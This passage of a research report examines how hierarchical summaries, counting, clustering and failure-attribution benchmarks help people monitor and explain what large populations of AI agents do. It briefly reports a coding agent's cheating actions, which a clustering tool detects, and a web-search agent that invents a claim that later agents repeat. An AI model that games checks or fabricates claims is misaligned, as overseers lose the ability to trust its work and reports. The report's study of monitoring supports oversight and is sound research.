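The computation is manageable. The four rounds of merging add less than 3% to the million calls for the individual summaries, so the work grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of transcripts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run of 130 billion tokens would split into 2.6 million pieces of 50,000 tokens each and need a fifth round.

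The final report, however, is five million times shorter than the records. It may be long enough to describe what most agents did, but patterns that involve few agents or leave only a minor trace in each record are likely to be lost long before it is written.

Suppose 10,000 of the million agents each reload the same ticket page a few times just before a sale opens, and together they crash the site. In any single transcript, the reloading is a trivial detail. The summarizing model has to drop four fifths of the text and, without the other transcripts, has no basis for keeping this detail. If one in ten of these agents' summaries mentions the reloading anyway, 1,000 mentions survive. With the summaries in random order, only about 17 of the 27,778 groups contain two or more mentions. In every other group, the merging model receives at most one, which a good summary would leave out as an isolated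 detail.

More careful first summaries would not solve the problem. Even if every summary of those 10,000 agents mentioned the reloading, only about 5% of the groups would contain two or more mentions.

Sorting helps much more. If the program sorted the summaries by website before merging them, the 1,000 mentions would fill about 28 groups and would be hard for a model to overlook. But someone has to choose to sort by website. Yan and colleagues sorted their summaries by training step because they wanted to study changes during training. That order would not help someone find a problem with one opponent.

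### Errors that travel upward

The best evidence on summaries of real agents comes from Anthropic, which monitors how people use its model Claude to control computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original sometimes contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The system then combines these summaries, usually one user's at a time, into a report on the activity.

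Combining summaries of many interactions can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test, or it may be one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser.

Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These are good results for the first level, but a summary complete enough to judge one user can still omit a detail that matters only across a million users. A 4% error rate would also mean 40,000 inaccurate summaries in every million.

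The combined reports are harder to check because they contain more abstract conclusions. Sumers and colleagues describe the reports as highly reliable in practice but give no accuracy figure for them. Reviewers checked a report only if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, so these checks would not reveal harmful use that a report had left out.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the mistakes agents make as text passes through several of them. It studied three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Some agents extract or summarise individual documents, a researcher agent combines the material into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. The systems summarise web pages instead of transcripts, but they compress text in stages much as transcript summarisers do. The table shows the share of each agent's sampled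 items that contained a mistake when checked against the text that agent had received.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract or summary of one document | 3.8% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q also writes summaries that cover all the documents found in a search, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences in those summaries had mistakes. Combining several texts, as every merging level has to do, is apparently much harder than condensing one.

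Some of these mistakes are missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. However, 79% of the mistakes in the notes of AI-Q's researcher were statements that its material didn't fully support. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators in 76% of cases. The systems also use different language models at different stages, so the number of documents isn't the only possible explanation. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models as orchestrators, which probably helps explain why the orchestrators make fewer mistakes than the researchers below them.

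Once a summary contains a false statement, the models at later stages tend to treat it as fact. In one case, a web-search agent invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully. A pipeline for a million transcripts has five stages, counting the individual summaries. If each stage corrupted 5% of the statements it passed on, about 23% would be wrong at the end, and if each corrupted 15%, more than half would be wrong.

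Hirsch and colleagues improved AI-Q by giving the orchestrator original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, though each of the last two figures has a standard error of about four points. The equivalent for a population of agents would be to let the model that writes the final report read the original transcripts, which it could do for a few dozen agents but not for all of them.

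### Counting instead of merging

Grouping counts before adding them up doesn't change the total. If a program records whether each agent reloaded the ticket page, the total is 10,000 whether the records are added all at once or in groups.

A language model should not be the one to count how often agents did something. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the British and American government AI institutes and others, warns that models often struggle to count things in long inputs and recommends cutting transcripts into smaller pieces. Zhao and colleagues do roughly this by having a model label one step at a time. The model chooses from 46 kinds of behavior and has to support each label with words that appear verbatim in that step. It labeled all 947,383 steps of 27,803 trajectories, and ordinary software then calculated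 how often each behavior occurred, which behaviors occurred together and which tended to follow one another.

Researchers can also check a language model's summary by counting how often the behaviour it describes occurs. Yan and colleagues trained a player with a reward that included a small bonus for each message it sent, and features showed that the player had started to send duplicates. The researchers then noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed that both habits had become more common late in training. The same search could test a language model's hypothesis about these habits before anyone relied on it.

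Rare behavior is hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 1,000 of a million transcripts contain a behavior, a model that finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 11,000 transcripts, of which only 9% would be real cases. An investigator can estimate the share of false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts.

Counting also requires a list of behaviors to count. A general list of 46 kinds of behavior is unlikely to include "reloads a ticket page before a sale", so the totals might show no sign of the crash.

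### Grouping similar records

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program can use embeddings to group similar records wherever they are in the collection, without anyone having to choose in advance what to sort by.

Clio uses a language model to note the topic of each conversation, a program to group the topics by their embeddings, and a language model to give each group a title and a description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a million would cost about $490. The same number of Diplomacy transcripts would probably cost more, because they are usually far longer than ordinary conversations.

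Clio also found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. This is closer to the problem of explaining a large population than anything in the Diplomacy study, because the pattern spanned many accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to discard groups with too few conversations or accounts, since a description of a very small group could identify someone. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule also removes rare patterns.

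*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a program that looks for actions that are more common in one set of agents than in others. The program summarises each action without the details of the task, places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one set is overrepresented. In one test, 79 of a coding agent's 4,006 actions (2.0%) belonged to a known way of cheating, and they formed a cluster that a person could find within minutes. Across three tests, reviewers who followed the program's suggested order would have looked at 6 to 23 times fewer actions before reaching the first case of misconduct than with random sampling.

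This approach needs a suitable comparison. If all the agents cheated equally often, no area of the map would stand out. Someone investigating the ticket crash could compare agents active just before the sale with agents active at the same hour on other days, and the reloading would probably be obvious. The investigator would again need to know part of the answer already, namely that the sale matters, but would at least know from the crash when to look.

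### Searching for something specific

An investigator who already suspects a cause can search every record for it and skip the merging. The simplest search looks for particular words. Dubois and colleagues tried this to find agents that had refused their task, but it missed clear refusals worded in unexpected ways. A language model that checks each transcript against a written definition handles varied wording better, but it sometimes reports content that isn't there.

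A language model can also miss a problem that nobody has described to it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the cheating actions, it described the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report explaining how the cheating worked.

Researchers usually know more about false alarms than about missed cases. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked transcripts that a language model had flagged on three benchmarks, and found that 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags they checked were correct. They didn't check for missed cases, which would have meant reading long transcripts that the model had not flagged. For a pattern spread thinly over many records, missed cases are a bigger problem than false alarms. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts and oversampling any rare category that matters.

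### Citations that lead back to the records

A narration is much easier to check if every claim cites the records behind it. Yan and colleagues told the merging model to quote short phrases and attach the identifier of the game they came from. Anthropic's system cites representative interactions, and its reviewers read those alongside a random sample of the same user's other interactions. The random sample matters because a model can cite real examples that fit its account even if the behaviour they show isn't typical.

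Citations are also poor evidence for causes, because establishing a cause requires experiments such as the reruns in AXIS. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and likewise concluded that detailed logs may not contain enough evidence for the claims people base on them.

An investigator can combine these methods so that each covers a weakness of another. Narrating a random sample can suggest what to look for, and embeddings can suggest patterns that the narration missed. A search of all the records can then count how often each pattern occurs, and people can check the citations. OpenAI could do this with its mathematical agents' transcripts, but it would still need to link each message to its recipients. Otherwise, the result would describe what each of the 10,000 agents did but not how they worked together.

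For personal agents, the first obstacle is getting the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it inherently hard to track how people use AI and which agents are active online, and lists privacy and the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings among the main challenges. A system like Clio lets a company publish general patterns without showing anyone's conversations, but the company must be able to process those conversations itself. Meta might be unable to do this with the planned version of Muse that hides users' content from it. And when a Muse agent negotiates with another company's agent, each company would have at most its own agent's record of the negotiation.

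## Finding the agent and step where a failure began

A language model's account of what agents did usually includes claims about causes, which can seldom be checked against a correct answer. Failure attribution is an exception because experts have labeled the correct answers for several hundred logs. A program receives the log of a team of language-model agents that failed at a task, and has to name the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. On the main benchmarks, the best methods of 2026 name the right agent in roughly 65% to 80% of logs, but the right step in only about 30% to 50%. These teams have fewer than six agents on average. When thousands of agents cause a failure together, it may not have begun at any single step.

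### One log and two answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, print a short log in which three agents plan a three-day visit to Walt Disney World. Their version goes well. Suppose instead that the search agent makes a mistake about the tickets:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Splits the request into smaller tasks |
| 2 | Search | Finds the theme parks |
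| 3 | Search | Reports that a standard ticket covers several parks a day, when it covers one |
| 4 | Planner | Drafts a plan with two parks on the first day |
| 5 | Verifier | Approves the plan |
| 6 | Planner | Recommends the plan and standard tickets |

The visitors are turned away at the second park. To find the decisive step, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, imagine correcting one step and letting the rest of the run unfold from there. If the run would then succeed, that step is a decisive error. Several steps may qualify, so the rule picks the earliest:

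t* = min { t : correcting step t would make the run succeed }.

Here, correcting step 3, 4 or 5 would probably save the trip, so the answer is step 3 and the search agent.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they count an error as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. By that rule, the run was recoverable until the verifier approved the plan, so the answer is the verifier at step 5. Both rules are sensible, but a program that gives the right answer for this run under one rule is wrong under the other.

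Agent accuracy is the share of logs in which a program identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. If the label is step 3, the answer "search agent, step 2" counts toward agent accuracy only. Finding the right step is harder partly because there are more steps than agents. In this log, a random guess has a one in three chance of identifying the right agent and a one in six chance for the right step.

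### Results on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems. The 126 short logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and the 58 long ones come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The experts who labeled the logs judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the teams.

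The simplest method gives a language model the whole log and asks it to name the agent and step where the failure began. On the long logs, this was barely better than guessing the step at random. Later methods first work out how the steps depend on one another.

One of these is CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. A language model divides the log into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that use each other's results. For each subtask, it describes what a correct result should have been. It then works backward from the end and marks the subtasks, agents and steps that fell short. Finally, it rules out those that only passed on an earlier error, and errors that the team later corrected.

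*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer alternative, EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that led there, noting where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also searches separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search yields at most two candidate steps. A language model then predicts which of these steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. EMFA doesn't check this prediction by rerunning anything either.

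The table shows accuracy when the methods do not know the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| CHIEF | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Both methods are far better than the simple prompt, but it is unclear which of the two is better. EMFA found the right step in only two more of the 58 long logs than CHIEF did, and CHIEF's published results come from a different language model. When another team tested CHIEF with GPT-4o, the model that EMFA uses, it did much worse, finding the right step in 15% of long logs and 26% of short ones.

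The choice of language model may matter as much as the method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly, without dependency graphs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long logs and the right step in 36%. On short logs, it named the right agent in 67% and the right step in 51%. These results are about as good as EMFA's, although the percentages suggest that the tests covered only 28 long and 63 short logs. In the paper's table, step accuracy on long logs ranges from 25% to 39% for the large commercial models and from 0% to 11% for the small open ones, a wide gap that Zheng and colleagues describe as modest.

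Even so, step accuracy is well below agent accuracy for every method in the table. A long log has about nine steps per agent, so knowing the agent leaves many steps to choose from. EMFA picks the wrong step in more than half of the long logs where it identifies the right agent.

### Replaying the run

FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. According to Wang and colleagues, it found the right step in 41% of the long logs, compared with 29% for CHIEF, when both were given the correct answer to the task. Liao and colleagues left FAMAS out of their comparison because it needs that answer, so EMFA's record on the long logs applies only to methods that don't need the answer.

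On the short logs, FAMAS found the right step in only 24% of cases, while CHIEF found it in 52%. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give FAMAS more data for its statistics. FAMAS's replays used about 430,000 tokens per long log, eight times as many as CHIEF. That is practical for a team of six, but repeatedly replaying a run as large as OpenAI's would not be.

Chen and colleagues tried a more selective replay. Their program reads the log, proposes up to three suspect steps, and reruns the team from each one with an instruction that steers the agent away from the suspected mistake. It checks only the next three steps, because later ones vary too much by chance. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33% and agent accuracy from 66% to 67%. Checking three steps can show that a correction improves what happens next, but not that the team would have completed its task.

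### Longer logs and earlier mistakes

Liao and colleagues sorted the 58 long logs into six tiers by length, from 5–16 steps to 113–130. EMFA's step accuracy held up relatively well as logs became longer, which is impressive because a random guess would find the step about once in ten tries in the shortest tier and about once in 120 in the longest. Agent accuracy was less stable, and both EMFA and CHIEF did worse on some of the longer logs. Liao and colleagues think the methods may miss failures that don't fit the patterns they look for, such as loops or errors passed from step to step.

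Each tier has only nine to eleven logs, so one log changes a tier's accuracy by about ten percentage points. The results are good evidence that accuracy doesn't fall sharply within 130 steps, but they can't establish a trend that extends to thousands of steps.

The position of the mistake may matter more than the length of the log. Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs in their own benchmark into thirds. Their program correctly identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third, 19% of those in the middle and 8% of those in the first. A poor plan at the start may look reasonable until the searches based on it fail, while a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby. Magentic-One's failures also usually begin early, with the orchestrator's initial plan.

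A long enough log won't fit into a language model's input. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a program that instead searches the log in pieces and keeps notes. Summarizing the pieces is another option, but it discards details, as the Diplomacy transcripts showed.

### What each agent saw

Who&When records what the agents wrote, but not everything they read. If the planner ignores the limit on standard tickets, the log may not show whether the planner received the search agent's report. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the Who&When logs leave out too much for a developer to attribute the failure reliably.

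Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records the input to every step, along with the agents' instructions and the system's design. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent with tools. The table shows how accuracy changed when they withheld some of this information from a program that could open any step. The program had the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

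| Information in the log | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No instructions or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Incomplete records reduced step accuracy by almost half, even though the logs contained every agent's output in the right order. Records of an open population would usually have larger gaps.

### Finding the step without labels

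Labeling logs takes experts a long time. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of that labeling. Their method, SOAP, needs a collection of runs known to have failed, but nobody has to mark where they went wrong.

An open language model reads each log, and the program turns its internal activity at each step into a list of numbers, vₜ. Most steps are ordinary, even in failed runs, so the collection mainly shows what ordinary steps look like. The program uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which these lists vary. It keeps a band of them and calculates q(vₜ), the average squared length of vₜ along the directions in the band. Decisive steps tend to have low values of q, so the program gives each step the score

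S(t) = 1 / (q(vₜ) + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The highest score may go to a late step that only repeats an earlier mistake. In the Disney log, that could be the final recommendation. SOAP therefore uses the language model's attention, which indicates how strongly it draws on earlier text when reading later text. Each step i receives part of the scores of the later steps that depend on it:

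final score of i = S(i) + γ × Bᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by attention to step i, and γ is between 0 and 1. The program names the step with the highest final score.

The table gives the size of the teams and logs in each set, and SOAP's step accuracy with two open models, which have eight and nine billion parameters. Correct-Error, a third benchmark, has mostly short logs.

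| Set of logs | Logs | Agents, average | Steps, average | Longest log | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 126 | 3.6 | 9 | 10 | 46–48% |
| Who&When, long | 58 | 5.7 | 52 | 130 | 29–34% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 2.7 | 21 | 59 | 36–43% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 2.1 | 29 | 50 | 23–30% |
| Correct-Error | 2,226 | 2.8 | 10 | 22 | 62–65% |

These are strong results for such small models, and on Who&When they are close to those of EMFA and Opus 5. But SOAP still relies on some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels of a fifth of the logs to choose the band, the value of γ and other settings. The choice of band makes a large difference. On the short Who&When logs, before the attention correction, step accuracy was 39% with the chosen band, compared with 12% with all directions.

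The correction for late symptoms also helped less on the long Who&When logs, where one would expect it to matter most. It raised step accuracy from 33% to 34% on those logs, compared with 39% to 48% on the short ones.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize decisive steps from a model's internal activity. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information about the failure that doesn't appear in its answers. That is plausible, but the probes were trained on labeled logs and the prompted model was not, so some of the difference may come from that training.

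### When experts disagree

All these scores depend on each log having one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree about what that answer is. If a team tries to answer a question by writing code and fails, one analyst may blame the decision not to search the web first, while another considers the plan sound and blames a later step. The analysts disagree because they have different ideas of how a good run would have gone.

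For a study by In and colleagues, three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. A benchmark with a single label per log would count many of these experts' answers as wrong.

However, the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a generous one could agree on the worst mistake and still leave many steps marked by only one of them. The 56% is therefore not the rate at which they disagreed about the decisive step. Chen and colleagues asked for one step per log. Before discussing the cases, their three annotators had an agreement of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is substantial, but the annotators still disagreed enough to make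 a perfect score against their labels meaningless.

In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them and compare this ranking with one built from a language model's repeated answers, giving a score from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs, where a random ranking scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that models had seemed bad at failure attribution because of how the benchmarks were designed, not because the models lacked the ability.

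The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The scores aren't comparable, because a ranking earns partial credit for steps that a single-answer test counts as wrong. The study also used newer models than the original tests of Who&When. Newer models such as Opus 5 do much better than chance even when only one answer counts, so the earlier models' weakness was partly real.

One way to avoid the disagreement is to create the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the error's origin is known. But this method gives each failure a single starting point, which may not be true of real failures.

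### Ten thousand agents and no decisive step

Suppose again that 10,000 agents reload a ticket page before a sale and crash the site, which can handle only 8,000. As with the marketplace that switched payment formats, removing any one agent would not change the outcome, so no step is decisive under Who&When's rule.

If the site could handle 9,999 agents, every agent would be decisive, and the rule would pick whichever reloaded first. Chen and colleagues' rule might instead pick the agent whose request took the site past its limit, though both agents did the same thing as all the others.

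*ASCon* (2026) allows a failure to have several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, but this helps only a little. It suits a failure with three faulty agents, but here it would list 10,000 agents, none of which did anything unusual. The useful explanation is that many agents had the same habit and the site had a limit. Shapley values, which Tang and colleagues used for simulated crashes, can at least divide the outcome among all the agents.

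Small errors can also add up within a team, for example when each agent drops one detail of the user's request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested CHIEF on failures caused by a series of minor deviations. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and flaws in a system's design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

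Sometimes the agents aren't at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set 12 aside because the agents' behavior had not caused the failure. A benchmark in which every log has an agent at fault can't test whether a program recognizes such cases. A program that always blames an agent loses no points for doing so on that benchmark, but in a large population it could blame one agent for an outcome that no agent caused alone.

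### From a team's log to a population's

The longest log in Who&When has 130 steps, while OpenAI's mathematical agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. The task's definitions also assume that one agent acts at a time, so there is always an earliest mistake. With 10,000 agents running at once, many can make mistakes at the same time, in parts of the group that haven't yet exchanged messages. Even for small teams that debate in rounds, the labels in *BLADE* (2026) specify an agent and a round instead of an exact step.

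Failure attribution may still be useful in a large population when a small team within it has its own task and a complete log. If a Muse agent launches five subagents to book a trip and the booking fails, the problem closely resembles those in the benchmarks. A program could examine the log on the user's own computer and report only which kind of agent was responsible.

Adding up a million such reports would be riskier. If programs find late mistakes much more often than early ones, as in the Magentic-One logs, the totals would probably undercount planning mistakes. Experts would have to label a random sample of the logs to estimate the size of the undercount.

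Failures that involve several owners' agents would be hard to attribute even with a complete log. If two agents try to buy the last ticket for different owners, one of them must fail. That agent might have got the ticket if one of its steps had been corrected, perhaps so that it acted a second sooner. That step would then count as a decisive error under the definition, even though correcting it would have made the other agent fail instead.
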